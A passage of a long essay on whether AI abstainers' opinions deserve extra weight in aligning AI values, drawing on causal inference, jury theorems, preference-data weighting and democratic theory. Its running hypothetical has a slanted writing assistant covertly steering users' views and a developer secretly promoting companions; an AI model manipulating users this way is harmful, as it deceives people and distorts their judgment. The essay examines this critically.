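The abstainers' average opinion can change even if no one changes their mind. Suppose 30% of one half of the abstainers support AI care and 10% of the other half do, so overall support is 20%. If the first half then starts using AI, support among the remaining abstainers falls to 10%.

In the hypothetical country, 2.5 million people with 30% support would join 95 million users who also had 30% support, so the users' average would stay the same. The calculation would give

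$$(30-30)-(10-20)=10,$$

which looks like ten points of AI influence on a population that has the same opinions as before. Sant'Anna and Xu (2023), in *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes*, derive the bias that arises when researchers wrongly ignore such changes in membership. They also find a cost on the other side, since allowing for changes that did not occur makes the estimate less precise, and they propose a statistical test to help researchers decide.

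The hypothetical pollsters avoid the simplest form of the problem by asking the same people twice, but they still have to decide how to classify abstainers who start using AI. They can keep everyone in their original group, but then some of the "abstainers" will have used AI for years. Or they can count only those who abstained throughout, who are likely to be the most committed. People switch quickly. According to Pew's figures, the group of American non-users shrank by roughly a quarter between 2024 and 2026.

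### Which people opt out

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models who chooses to work without AI. Each person has a preference $\theta$ about how a task should turn out, such as the political slant of an article. She can accept the AI's default answer, explain what she wants, or do the work herself. If she uses the AI, her loss is the squared distance between its output and her preference, plus any effort she spends explaining. If she does the work herself, her loss is a fixed amount $\Gamma$. People with common preferences accept the default because it is nearly right for them. People further from the average explain what they want. For people with the most unusual preferences, getting a satisfactory answer takes more effort than doing the task, so they work without AI.

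A simple case shows how untypical this makes abstainers. Suppose explaining oneself takes so much effort that nobody tries, and preferences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person then opts out if her squared distance from the default exceeds $\Gamma$. With $\Gamma=4$, the people who opt out are those more than two standard deviations from the average, about 4.6% of the population. They come equally from both ends, so their average preference is the same as everyone else's, even though none of them is near it.

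That balance disappears if the AI has a slant. In the model, the further an AI's default is from what people want, the more they lose by working with it. If the default moves up by one standard deviation, about 16% of people opt out, over 99% of them from the lower end. The abstainers' average is then about 1.5 standard deviations below the population's, and the users' average is about 0.3 above it. The model holds everyone's preferences fixed, so the AI has not persuaded anyone. But a pollster who compared current users with current abstainers, before and after the slant, would conclude that the AI had moved users by almost 1.8 standard deviations relative to abstainers.

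The people who abstain are not necessarily those with the most unusual preferences. Working without AI may be harder for someone with rare tastes. In one simulation that assumed this, a middle band of people, between 0.64 and 1.27 standard deviations from the average, consistently worked without AI, while those at the extremes kept using it. The simulation covers only people who abstain because AI suits them badly. Someone who refuses AI on principle might have ordinary preferences about everything else.

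Unusual people can help keep training data varied. Castro and colleagues simulated AI systems that learn from their own users' output, which makes the output more and more uniform. Adding human-made content from the most extreme 1% of the population preserved far more variety than adding content from the middle 50% (a variance of 0.57 compared with 0.05). So a developer that wants variety has reason to seek out people at the extremes, but those people are a poor guide to what a typical AI user would have thought.

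### What a perfect estimate would leave open

Even if we solved all these problems and knew that AI had raised users' support by exactly 20 points, or 19 million people, we wouldn't know how many of them learned something, as Ruth did, and how many had a slanted assistant, as Daniel did. The estimate would be the same if all 19 million were like Ruth and there were nothing wrong with the majority's values.

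Twenty points is also a net figure. AI could have persuaded 25 million users to approve and 6 million to disapprove, and it could have misled people in both groups. Because opposite effects can cancel out, an estimate of zero would not show that AI had left people's values unchanged.

The baseline is also not a standard of what people ought to value. Carroll and colleagues note that preferences which develop without AI are not guaranteed to be good, and that changing people may be the purpose of some systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots. If users would not have learned how well the companions work had they abstained from AI, 35% is only what their support would have been without that knowledge. A developer that treated 34.5% as the country's real opinion would be overruling 19 million people in favour of views they no longer hold. To find out whether they changed their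 minds for good reasons, someone would have to examine what their AI systems told them, which the polls do not record.

### Abstention by lot

Many of the problems with the comparison arise because abstainers select themselves. A government or research institute could instead choose 4,000 AI users at random and ask a random half to stop using AI for six months. The two halves would then differ on average only in their use of AI, so the difference between their later opinions would estimate the effect of stopping without assuming parallel trends. An experiment of this size would probably detect a difference of 5 points but would usually miss one of 2.

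A lottery also avoids treating one group's values as the reference because of how its members have chosen to live. Every user has the same chance of being drawn, as with jury service, and those who are drawn go back to ordinary life afterwards.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind, though it did not measure values. The researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or, as a control, for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference was 0.16.

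The experiment included only paid volunteers who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group complied fully, compared with 92% of the control group. Dropout was 14% in the two-week group and 26% in the control group, whose members stood to earn a bonus of $5.71 rather than $80. Zhao and colleagues report that their estimates were similar when they adjusted for the difference in dropout.

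A lottery that chose citizens to abstain would face the same difficulties on a larger scale. If many of those chosen refuse, those who agree are again self-selected. The usual remedy is to compare everyone chosen to abstain with everyone not chosen, whether or not they complied. This keeps the comparison fair but shrinks the measured effect. If 80% comply and abstaining changes support by 10 points, the experiment will show a change of about 8 points.

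This design is modelled on experiments with social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stop using Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Compared with people who kept using it, those who stopped became less polarised in their views on policy but also knew less about the news. So abstaining can change opinions within a month, partly by cutting people off from information. Brookings (2026) describes another experiment, from 2020, in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their screen time. A long abstention from AI would probably need similar monitoring, and some of those drawn might reasonably object to it.

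### What a short abstention cannot show

A lottery among users measures the effect of stopping AI use, which may differ from the effect of never having started. Suppose Daniel gives up his writing assistant for two weeks and still approves of AI care. The assistant may never have influenced him, or its influence may have lasted. In the British persuasion experiments, most of AI's effect on opinions faded over several months, but a small part remained. A short abstention can at best remove the part that fades quickly, while the check is mainly meant to catch lasting changes.

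Researchers could avoid this by giving AI to randomly chosen non-users instead. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, such an experiment only measures the effect on new users, and the pool of non-users is shrinking. In their own experiment, loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, which suggests that long-time users may respond differently from beginners.

Giving up AI also changes more than a person's exposure to its opinions. The participants met more people face to face, and some asked friends, relatives or colleagues what they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. If Mei did the same, she might come to value human company more and turn against AI care for that reason, even if her companion had never tried to influence her. Her friends might also pass on what their own chatbots had told them. Choosing whole towns by lot to give up AI would reduce this second problem,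 but it would cost far more, and people in those towns would still read newspapers and watch films made with the help of AI.

Lifelong abstainers have gone years without using AI directly, while people chosen by lottery to abstain would do so for only six months. If both groups differed from AI users in the same way on a question, the evidence for AI influence would be stronger than either comparison could provide alone, because self-selection could not explain the lottery result and the short trial could not explain the difference between the long-standing groups. If only the lifelong abstainers differed, the cause could be a lasting effect of AI or the kind of people who choose to abstain.

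## How much weight a few independent people can claim

The third premise is that the abstainers' independence gives their judgment extra weight. The main argument comes from the mathematics of voting. Millions of people who listen to the same source can together know less than a few hundred people who don't.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a proof that a majority can be far more reliable than any of its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), his theorem concerns a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter has the same chance of choosing the correct option, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters are independent, so learning that one of them is right doesn't make it more likely that the others are. Under these assumptions, the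 probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

If voters decide independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84% of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority in a group of 1,001 is right less than 0.1% of the time. So independence only helps people who do better than a coin toss. Someone who has never seen an AI companion may have an independent opinion of them and still be wrong.

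Voters can fail to be independent even if they never speak to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, imagine jurors who judge a defendant more kindly when the sun is shining. Even if he is guilty, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the day is sunny, and therefore that the next juror will acquit him too. A chatbot that millions of people consult could have the same effect as the weather. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, warn of a "monoculture of advice". They add that this risk depends on how similar different models' answers are and how closely people follow them, and that there is still little evidence of people handing decisions over to AI.

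### How much copying it takes

A standard model of common influence adds an "opinion leader". Each voter copies the leader with probability $\pi$ and otherwise makes up her own mind. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is

$$\rho = \pi^2.$$

The correlation between two votes comes only from cases where both voters copy the leader, which occur with probability $\pi \times \pi$. Even a correlation of 0.01 therefore means that each voter copies the leader one time in ten.

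Occasional copying is enough to undo Condorcet's result. Suppose the 95 million AI users are each right 55% of the time when they think for themselves, but copy the same chatbot one time in ten. When the chatbot is wrong, only 0.9 × 55% = 49.5% of them vote correctly, and in so large a group the wrong side is almost certain to win. The majority is then right only when the chatbot is. If the chatbot is also right 55% of the time, the majority is no more accurate than one user thinking alone.

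In this example, the tipping point comes when voters copy the leader one time in eleven. This follows from the general threshold Karge uses, $\Delta p/(1+\Delta p)$, where $\Delta p$ is the voters' own lead for the correct option, here 10 percentage points. If voters copy less often than that, a large enough majority can outvote the leader's mistakes. The political scientist Krishna Ladha had already shown in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion survives if the average correlation between votes is small enough, and he saw free speech as a way to keep it small.

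### Counting independent opinions

Statisticians can convert correlated opinions into an equivalent number of independent ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, credit the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If $n$ opinions have an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is as uncertain as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

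independent opinions. With $\rho=0$, every opinion counts in full. With any fixed positive $\rho$, the effective number never exceeds $1/\rho$, however many people join.

| Group | People | Assumed $\rho$ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 95 million | 0.01 | 100 |
| Abstainers with little in common | 1,000 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Abstainers from one church or movement | 1,000 | 0.01 | 91 |

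So a thousand abstainers could supply five times as much independent information as all the users together. They would lose that advantage if they belonged to the same church or movement. The correlations in the table are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for either group.

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured something similar among AI systems by having up to 30 copies of a language model solve problems, read each other's answers and revise their own. On difficult mathematical word problems, 30 copies produced about as much variety as 1.8 independent ones. Mixing different models raised the maximum variety, while changing how the copies communicated did not. This somewhat supports the idea that a few outsiders add more than many extra insiders, though the outsiders here were also machines.

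The effective number measures how widely a group's average is likely to scatter, not how often its majority is right. If about 100 independent voters are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right in roughly 84% of votes. The 95 million users also have an effective number of 100, but in the chatbot example their majority was right in only 55% of votes, because the chatbot's mistakes affected all of them at once.

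### Errors that a whole group shares

Adding people reduces random error, but not a bias that everyone in the group shares. Dietrich and Spiekermann call a problem "hard" when the circumstances mislead people, so that each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. As a group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the proportion of problems that are easy. If chatbots favour AI companions regardless of the facts, AI care may be a hard problem for users, and asking more users would make a wrong majority more likely. It may also be a hard problem for abstainers, if the distrust that keeps them away from chatbots also biases them against AI companions.

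Suppose both groups estimate what percentage of elderly people would be lonelier with an AI companion than with a human carer. Individual guesses typically miss their group's long-run average by 20 points. With an effective number of 100, chance throws the users' average off by about 2 points. Now suppose that slanted AI also makes every user guess 10 points too low. The typical error of their average becomes

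$$\sqrt{\text{bias}^2+\frac{20^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}}=\sqrt{10^2+2^2}\approx 10.2 \text{ points}.$$

Raising the effective number to 500 would reduce this only to about 10.0. If the abstainers' distrust makes them guess 10 points too high, they do no better than the users, but the midpoint between the two groups' guesses would be nearly right. So abstainers can be worth listening to even if they are no better at judging, provided they err in the opposite direction. If the users had no bias, though, the midpoint would be 5 points too high.

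### Whether values can be correct

The question of how many people would be lonelier has a correct answer, but there may be no correct answer to whether it is acceptable to leave a parent in the care of an AI companion.

If there are moral truths, Condorcet's reasoning applies in principle, but it is hard to know who is right more often than not. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that a person who was usually wrong would notice her failures and start to reverse her opinions. But noticing them requires feedback, which a weather forecaster gets every day and nobody gets about how to treat elderly parents.

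Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the jury theorem as an argument for letting the public decide what values AI should have. They point out that supporters of rule by experts could use the same theorem to argue that only experts should vote. Any group that considers itself competent and independent, including the abstainers, could make the same argument for its own members. Steingrüber and Baum also see a tension in assuming that an objective answer exists, because uncertainty about this is part of what draws people to democratic approaches.

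If values are only preferences to be counted, there is no error for independence to reduce. If 52.25 million users approve of AI care, the count is still 52.25 million even if they all got the idea from one chatbot. A cook whose guests all want fish because they saw the same television programme still has to buy fish for all of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann explicitly exclude cases where people's own opinions determine what is correct. Someone could still discount preferences that came from undue influence, but that argument relies on the first premise again. It might justify discounting Daniel's preference, because his writing assistant was slanted, but it doesn't make an abstainer's preference worth more than that of Ruth, who asked a chatbot and got accurate facts.

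Third, the question may be what people would value on reflection. People can then be right or wrong about, for example, what Daniel would think of AI care if he heard both sides and spent some months away from his assistant. People's present opinions are evidence of what they would think on reflection, though shared influence weakens that evidence. But 95% of these people use AI, and the abstainers' opinions indicate what a user like Daniel would conclude only if abstainers resemble him apart from their use of AI. That is doubtful, because they chose to abstain. Reflection might also include asking an AI system for counterarguments, so some users may already have reflected more than the abstainers.

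This is probably the most promising reading for the abstainers. But it makes them useful as evidence about other people, which is close to the second premise. It doesn't make them better moral judges.

### Giving the abstainers' answers more weight

A developer that accepted the third premise could apply it to its preference data, the raters' choices between pairs of answers. Training a model to score answers from these choices usually consists of minimising something like

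$$L=-\sum_i w_i \log \sigma\big(r(a_i)-r(b_i)\big),$$

where $a_i$ is the answer a rater preferred, $b_i$ is the one she rejected, $r$ is the model's score, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Normally every weight $w_i$ is 1. If everyone in the invented country supplied one comparison, the 5 million abstainers would need a weight of 19 each to equal the 95 million users, since 95/5 = 19.

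With that weight, support for AI care would be 40% (the average of 55% and 25%) instead of 53.5%. A much smaller weight would also bring support below half, as long as it was above 3.8.

Independence alone can't justify such weights, although the effective-number formula seems to support them. If $\rho$ is 0.01 in both groups, each group counts as about 100 independent opinions, so the two should have equal influence, which gives each abstainer 19 times the weight of an AI user. If the abstainers' $\rho$ is 0.001, all 5 million of them count as about 1,000 opinions, and each should have 190 times the weight. Both results assume that neither group is biased and that the two groups' errors are unrelated. On those assumptions, the calculation gives the same weights to any 5 million people who get their opinions from a separate source, such as a sect that reads only its own newspaper, yet few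 people would give each member of the sect 19 votes.

In practice, people who do not use AI also rarely appear in preference data. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) reports that the raters don't even represent AI's users, and that about half of OpenAI's raters came from the Philippines and Bangladesh. If abstainers supplied 100 out of 100,000 comparisons, each of those comparisons would need a weight of 999 to balance the rest, and the model would learn the quirks of a few people. Ranking chatbot answers also means using a chatbot, so a strict abstainer could not do the job. A developer could instead ask abstainers about general principles in a paper survey and consider the results when writing its values specification.

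A single weight would also apply to everything the abstainers rated, including questions on which nobody suspects AI influence. A developer could set a different weight for each topic, but it would have to decide which topics AI had distorted. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises an argument by the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov that neither human feedback nor written principles can justify an AI system's answers where reasonable people disagree. Steingrüber and Baum reply that feedback and principles are techniques for putting values into a system and leave open who should choose those values. Weighting likewise leaves open who should choose the weight, since the training works equally well with a weight of 1, 4 or 19.

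### What Arrow's and Sen's theorems add

Mishra applies two results from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, to human feedback. The first, by the economist Kenneth Arrow, concerns rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options. If such a rule always respects unanimous preferences, produces a consistent ranking, and compares any two options without regard to a third, it must give all power to one person.

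Suppose the developer's model could recommend AI care, stay neutral or warn against it. Suppose also, using percentages from an example of Mishra's, that 30% of people rank the options in that order, 45% prefer neutral, then warn, then recommend, and 25% prefer warn, then recommend, then neutral. A majority of 55% prefers recommending to neutrality, 75% prefer neutrality to warning, and 70% prefer warning to recommending, so each option loses to another in a majority vote. Changing the weights of the three groups breaks this cycle only if one group gets at least half of the total, and a group with more than half decides every comparison by itself.

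Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out extra weight for abstainers, because its ban on dictators applies to a single person, not a group of 5 million. But Mishra calls that ban a weak condition and says truly democratic voting requires equal weights.

The second result, by the economist Amartya Sen, concerns choices that belong to one person, such as the colour of her walls. Sen proved that no rule can guarantee even two people one such choice each and also respect unanimous preferences in every case. For the abstainers, the idea that some choices are personal matters more than the proof. If Ruth and her mother should decide for themselves how the mother lives, neither the users nor the abstainers should decide for them, whatever weight each group has.

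### Mill's plural voting

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the best-known proposal for unequal votes in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Nearly every adult would have a vote, and better-educated people would have several. In an earlier essay he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a lawyer or a doctor. He also insisted that people with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else. A weight of 19, which would give 5 million people as many votes as the other 95 million, is far outside his scale. A weight of 4 is within it and would still reverse the decision on AI care.

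*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) gives this idea some mathematical support. It shows that an arbitrary sequence of independent voters almost never satisfies the theorem's conclusion, but that suitable weights make success almost certain, even if every voter keeps a weight of at least one. The extra weight has to go to the more rational voters. Critics of Mill object that occupation is a poor guide to rationality, that educated people share class interests that can bias them in the same way, and that whoever draws up the scale can favour people like themselves. Mill admitted in his autobiography that hardly anybody liked the proposal.

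Abstaining from AI is probably a worse guide than education to how well people judge moral questions. The most common major reason that American non-users gave Pew was lack of interest, which is very weak evidence about their moral judgment. Even if abstainers did judge better, that might not entitle them to more say.

Anyone willing to give up AI could at least gain this extra weight, whereas most people in Mill's time could not become lawyers. But if anyone could get 19 votes by abstaining, political movements would recruit abstainers and tell them how to vote, which would make them less independent. If this raised the correlation among the 5 million from 0.001 to 0.01, their effective number would fall from about 1,000 to about 100.

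## Whether better judgment gives a group authority over others

Suppose the abstainers see something about AI care that the users miss. Perhaps elderly people who live with companions slowly lose touch with their neighbours, and only people without a companion still notice. The fourth premise is that such insight, together with the other premises, justifies a public role for the abstainers. If that role includes a power to block, 5 million people could stop something that 53.5 million approve of.

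### Estlund on experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2008) argues against rule by the wise, which he calls *epistocracy*. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and he is willing to grant that some people know more about which ones are better. But he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule, and calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

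Most citizens never consented to their government, so political power needs a different justification. Estlund requires one that is acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Crazy or vicious views, such as the belief that one race may rule the others, do not qualify, but a mistaken view can. Even if the pope knew God's will, Estlund says, it would not follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. He does not say exactly which views qualify, although much of his argument depends on this.

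Ruth, who learned accurate facts about the companions from a chatbot, could object that the abstainers have never used one and don't know how well it works. We have assumed that the abstainers understand more than she does, so she would be wrong. But her doubt is neither crazy nor vicious, so by Estlund's standard the abstainers' insight can't justify giving them power over her.

Estlund's reply to Mill's plural voting helps explain why such doubts are reasonable. He grants that a well-educated population tends to rule more wisely. It doesn't follow that the educated part of a population rules more wisely than the whole, because educated people may share a bias that does more harm than their education does good. Even if a government chose a sample of educated people that matched the population in race, class and gender, someone could still reasonably suspect a bias that nobody knows how to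 measure.

Similarly, a country might think more clearly about AI care if everyone used less AI, even if the people who currently abstain are poor judges of it because they distrust new technology. Choosing abstainers by lot would partly answer this objection, since their earlier attitudes would not be the reason they abstained. Users could still suspect that six months without AI had left the abstainers less informed, just as people who gave up Facebook became less informed about the news.

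Abstainers might reply that they claim only a special sensitivity to what AI changes, not general wisdom. Estlund considers a similar claim about rural voters, who may notice things that city dwellers overlook. He rejects this too as a basis for political power, because rural life may also bring limitations that cancel out the insight. He applies the same reasoning to victims of injustice, whom many people consider especially good judges of what justice requires. But he is less confident in rejecting these narrower claims and leaves them open to reconsideration.

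His argument also allows for unequal power on other grounds. Estlund is not sure he would reject the extra voting power of legislators and judges, or the greater influence that a Rhode Islander has over the US Congress compared with a New Yorker. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of the book, argues that Estlund does not even rule out every form of epistocracy. So the abstainers could have a special role if it could be justified without claiming that they are wiser.

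Estlund's account of why people should obey majority decisions partly supports the abstainers. If fairness were all that mattered, we could replace elections with coin tosses, which treat everyone equally because no one can affect the result. He thinks we reject coin tosses because we expect people's views to be better than random. If one slanted chatbot misled most voters, their decision might be no better than a coin toss, and people would have less reason to obey it. But that would not give them a reason to obey the abstainers instead. When a court discovers that someone bribed a jury, it orders a new trial rather than letting spectators who guessed correctly give the verdict.

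### Political equality

Other philosophers object to unequal power more directly. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano starts from the fact that people disagree about what is fair, and that each person's judgment leans towards her own interests and experience. If one group's judgment prevails, everyone else has reason to fear that their interests will receive less attention. When people have an equal say, they can see that society treats them as equals even when they lose. An AI user could see this after losing a national vote, but not if abstainers overruled her because of how she forms her opinions.

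In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues that people can object to being ranked below someone in a social hierarchy even if that person makes excellent decisions. But he also describes "tempering factors" that make a hierarchy less objectionable, such as being able to leave it. Several apply to the abstainers, since anyone may join them by giving up AI and their power might cover only a few questions. The option of joining is worth less to someone whose job requires AI.

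In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) makes a similar objection to judicial review, the power of courts to strike down legislation. He points out that judges disagree about rights just as citizens do, and settle their disagreements by voting. Judicial review therefore replaces a vote among many people or their representatives with a vote among a few judges. The abstainers would also have to vote. Since 25% of them approve of AI care, 3.75 million opponents would outvote 1.25 million supporters and override the 53.5 million people in the whole country who approve.

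Waldron also doubts that courts reach better decisions. Courts worry about whether they are entitled to decide, so they write mostly about precedents and constitutional texts. He compares the few paragraphs on the central moral questions of abortion in the US Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* opinion with the hundred or so pages on them in a 1966 British parliamentary debate. An abstainers' council could likewise spend its time proving that AI had distorted the majority's values and say little about whether elderly people do well with companions.

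Waldron quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who observed that people sometimes can't appreciate a group's plight unless they belong to it. This is a reason to let those affected decide. Most of the families who would live with the consequences of AI care are families of AI users. The abstainers may be independent partly because they have less experience of what they are judging.

### Brennan's defence of rule by the competent

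Jason Brennan, an American philosopher, thinks Estlund asks the wrong question. In "The Right to a Competent Electorate" (2011), he imagines a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts a defendant. The defendant can reasonably complain even if everyone else accepts the jury's authority. Brennan argues that citizens have the same complaint against ignorant or irrational voters, who also hold power that others can't escape.

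*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post about that article, quotes Brennan's reply to the charge that he confuses experts with bosses. He agrees that expertise isn't enough to justify power over others, but claims that incompetence can disqualify someone from holding it. Under this principle, the anti-authority tenet, people who are ignorant, irrational or morally unreasonable may lose political power in order to protect everyone else.

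Brennan's view could support a complaint by Mei's father. If his country adopts AI care because people like Daniel used slanted writing assistants, he must live with a decision that many voters reached badly. Removing the national majority would require excluding slightly more than 7 million steered supporters. In a dissertation on Estlund, Hall suggests that procedures that reduce the power of the ignorant might also meet the requirement that they be acceptable to all qualified points of view.

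But this argument fits the abstainers poorly. Ruth uses AI and is well informed, so using it is not a sign of incompetence. Some abstainers know almost nothing about the companions and would fail a fair test. And if the 7 million lost their votes on this question, each abstainer would still have only one vote. Brennan's argument might justify testing voters, but it doesn't justify a veto for people who happen to avoid a particular technology. A test would also need examiners, and AI users could reasonably distrust examiners whom the abstainers chose.

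### Democratic and expert-led alignment

The same dispute also arises in AI alignment. Steingrüber and Baum call an approach to choosing an AI system's values epistocratic if it defers to moral experts or theories, and democratic if the people affected decide. They think the danger of expert-led alignment has more to do with coercion than authority. A values specification doesn't usually command users to do anything, but it can prevent them from doing what they want. If it does, the people who chose the values are coercing the users through the AI system.

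Whether this is coercion depends on the alternatives. In Steingrüber and Baum's example, an assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user doesn't coerce her if she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. Similarly, if abstainers persuaded one developer to stop its model from recommending AI care, Ruth could ask a different model. But if a law gave abstainers a veto over every developer's specification, she couldn't get a recommendation by switching models, although she could still buy a companion herself. The abstainers would need a much stronger justification for the law than for influencing one developer.

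But this analysis leaves out what happened to Daniel. His assistant never stopped him from doing anything, and he could have switched to another at any time, but he didn't know he had a reason to. A choice of assistants does little to protect people from influence they don't notice, especially if the assistants all have the same slant.

Steingrüber and Baum suggest that experts might avoid the charge of arbitrary coercion by using a decision rule for moral uncertainty. One such rule gives each moral view $i$ a probability $p_i$, estimates how good that view considers an option $a$ to be, and chooses the option with the highest total

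$$\sum_i p_i\,C_i(a).$$

A developer might be 60% confident that recommending AI care is mildly good (+1) and 40% confident that it is seriously wrong (−3). The expected value is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the developer should stay neutral, which scores 0. The abstainers' concern has changed the decision without giving them any power. But someone still has to choose the probabilities and scores, and a developer that wanted to sell companions could easily choose different ones.

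Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose another way to limit the majority's influence. They argue that developers should train AI for competence within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, even when people's ratings favour something else. On this view, developers should not build a chatbot that flatters people just because people often reward agreement. Within these limits, the proposal leaves a wide range of value choices to users. A model could not exaggerate how reliably a companion detects falls, however many users would like to hear it, but the trade-off between a parent's safety and her human company looks like one that users could decide.

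Kazeev and Phan can defend their floor with tests, such as whether a model's forecasts come true. No comparable test could show that the abstainers are right about elderly care. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts alone or the public alone may not be enough, and they favour combining the two. One arrangement they mention would let the public identify the relevant reasons and experts add missing ones or veto some. Abstainers could have a similar role. For example, they could ask a developer to consider loneliness, but not decide how much it matters.

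### Protecting a minority and correcting a majority

Minorities sometimes have the right to stop a majority, but the abstainers could use such a right for two different purposes. They could protect their own way of life, for example by demanding that care homes keep human staff for residents who refuse AI companions. Or they could try to correct other people's values, for example by demanding that Mei not leave her father with an AI companion, even though both of them are content with the arrangement.

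The usual arguments for minority rights support protecting a minority. A majority has little reason to look after people whose votes it doesn't need, and those people are too few to protect themselves by voting. They may also have more at stake. If all care homes dismiss their human staff, an abstainer loses the only kind of care she would accept, while an AI user saves some money.

None of this applies when the majority is deciding about its own affairs. AI users have good reason to consider their own interests, and an abstainer who objects to Mei's arrangement has less at stake than Mei does. To justify a correction, the abstainers would have to say that users misunderstand their own interests. They would again be claiming better judgment, which Estlund considers open to reasonable dispute. He makes a similar distinction when he discusses rural voters. If city dwellers would exploit rural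 voters, that may be a good reason to give rural voters equal votes, even if nobody believes they have special insight.

Elderly parents are affected by what their children decide, and they may be too few or too frail to resist. They may need someone to protect them, but that is a reason to give elderly people a say whether or not they use AI. Many elderly people do abstain from AI, but their claim would come from their age, so younger abstainers would not share it.

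### Ely's case for guarding the process

The best defence of a check does not claim that abstainers have better values. It comes from the American legal scholar John Hart Ely, who argued in *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (1978) that courts may override elected majorities to repair the democratic process, but not to impose values that judges consider fundamental. This became the central idea of his 1980 book, *Democracy and Distrust*.

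Ely compared courts to a referee, who steps in when a team gains an unfair advantage, not when the wrong team scores. He argued that the political process malfunctions when politicians block the channels of political change to stay in power, or when a majority systematically favours itself at the expense of a minority whose support it doesn't need. He found support for this approach in a footnote to a 1938 Supreme Court decision about filled milk. The footnote suggested that judges should look more closely at laws that restrict political participation or that may result from prejudice against isolated minorities.

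He also argued that constitutions are bad at preserving particular values. The United States banned alcohol in its constitution in 1919 and repealed the ban fourteen years later. A rule that let abstainers keep AI care out of every values specification might also be repealed.

Abstainers could instead protect how people form their values and let people decide what those values are. Ely thought judges were suited to refereeing because they are comparative outsiders, whose careers depend much less on elections than politicians' careers do. Abstainers are outsiders to AI, since they don't rely on the assistants whose influence they would be assessing. But Ely added that judges have no special access to the people's genuine values, in large part because they are outsiders. He dismissed claims about what people would want if they "understood" as probably "little more than self-deluding projections".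 He would probably say the same about abstainers' claims that users would really oppose AI care if they didn't have chatbots.

In the invented country, a referee of this kind could respond to Daniel's case by requiring the developer to remove the slant from its writing assistant and tell users about it, then having the pollsters repeat their question after several months. If 55% of users still approved of AI care, she would have no further complaint. She could do all this without deciding whether AI care is acceptable.

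Mei's case is harder because, to decide whether her attachment to her companion is a malfunction, the referee must decide what kind of attachment to a machine is healthy. That is close to what the country disagrees about. Laurence Tribe, another American legal scholar, raised a similar objection against Ely in 1980. He argued that judges can't tell which features of a political process are defects without relying on contested values. Doerfler and Moyn (2022) write that Ely's distinction between process and substance collapses. They also think his argument against judges who discover values may well contradict his argument for the role he leaves them.

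A review in Commonweal, also titled *Democracy and Distrust*, found a similar problem in Ely's treatment of women. American women gained a constitutional right to vote only in 1920, so male voters and politicians were responsible for many older laws that treated women differently. Ely thought that courts could send such laws back to legislatures for reconsideration, and that legislatures could pass them again now that women had the vote. The review raises the question of how a court could tell whether women had been subtly intimidated into going along with the second decision. The same problem arises when a poll on AI care is repeated. If users still approve after the developer removes the slant, they may have reconsidered, or the earlier influence may have lasted.

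Better evidence would strengthen the abstainers' case. *The Elysian Foundations of Election Law* (McLoughlin, 2011) draws the lesson from Ely's book that courts can more easily justify intervening in the political process when the empirical evidence is clear. An internal document in which a developer orders its assistant to promote companions would be clear evidence of hidden steering. The 20-point difference between users and abstainers is weaker evidence because it depends on the parallel trends assumption.

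A fair check must also cover distortion in either direction. Suppose the slant had instead turned users against the companions, so that their support fell from 30% to 10%. AI would have distorted their values just as much, and the difference between the two groups' shifts would be 25 points. But three-quarters of the abstainers oppose AI care, so most of them would like the result and have little reason to complain. If only abstainers can start an inquiry, they will probably catch mainly the steering that produces outcomes they dislike. For the check to protect users from steering in either direction, other people must also be able to start an inquiry, or one must start automatically whenever the two groups' shifts differ by enough.

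### Bickel's counter-majoritarian difficulty

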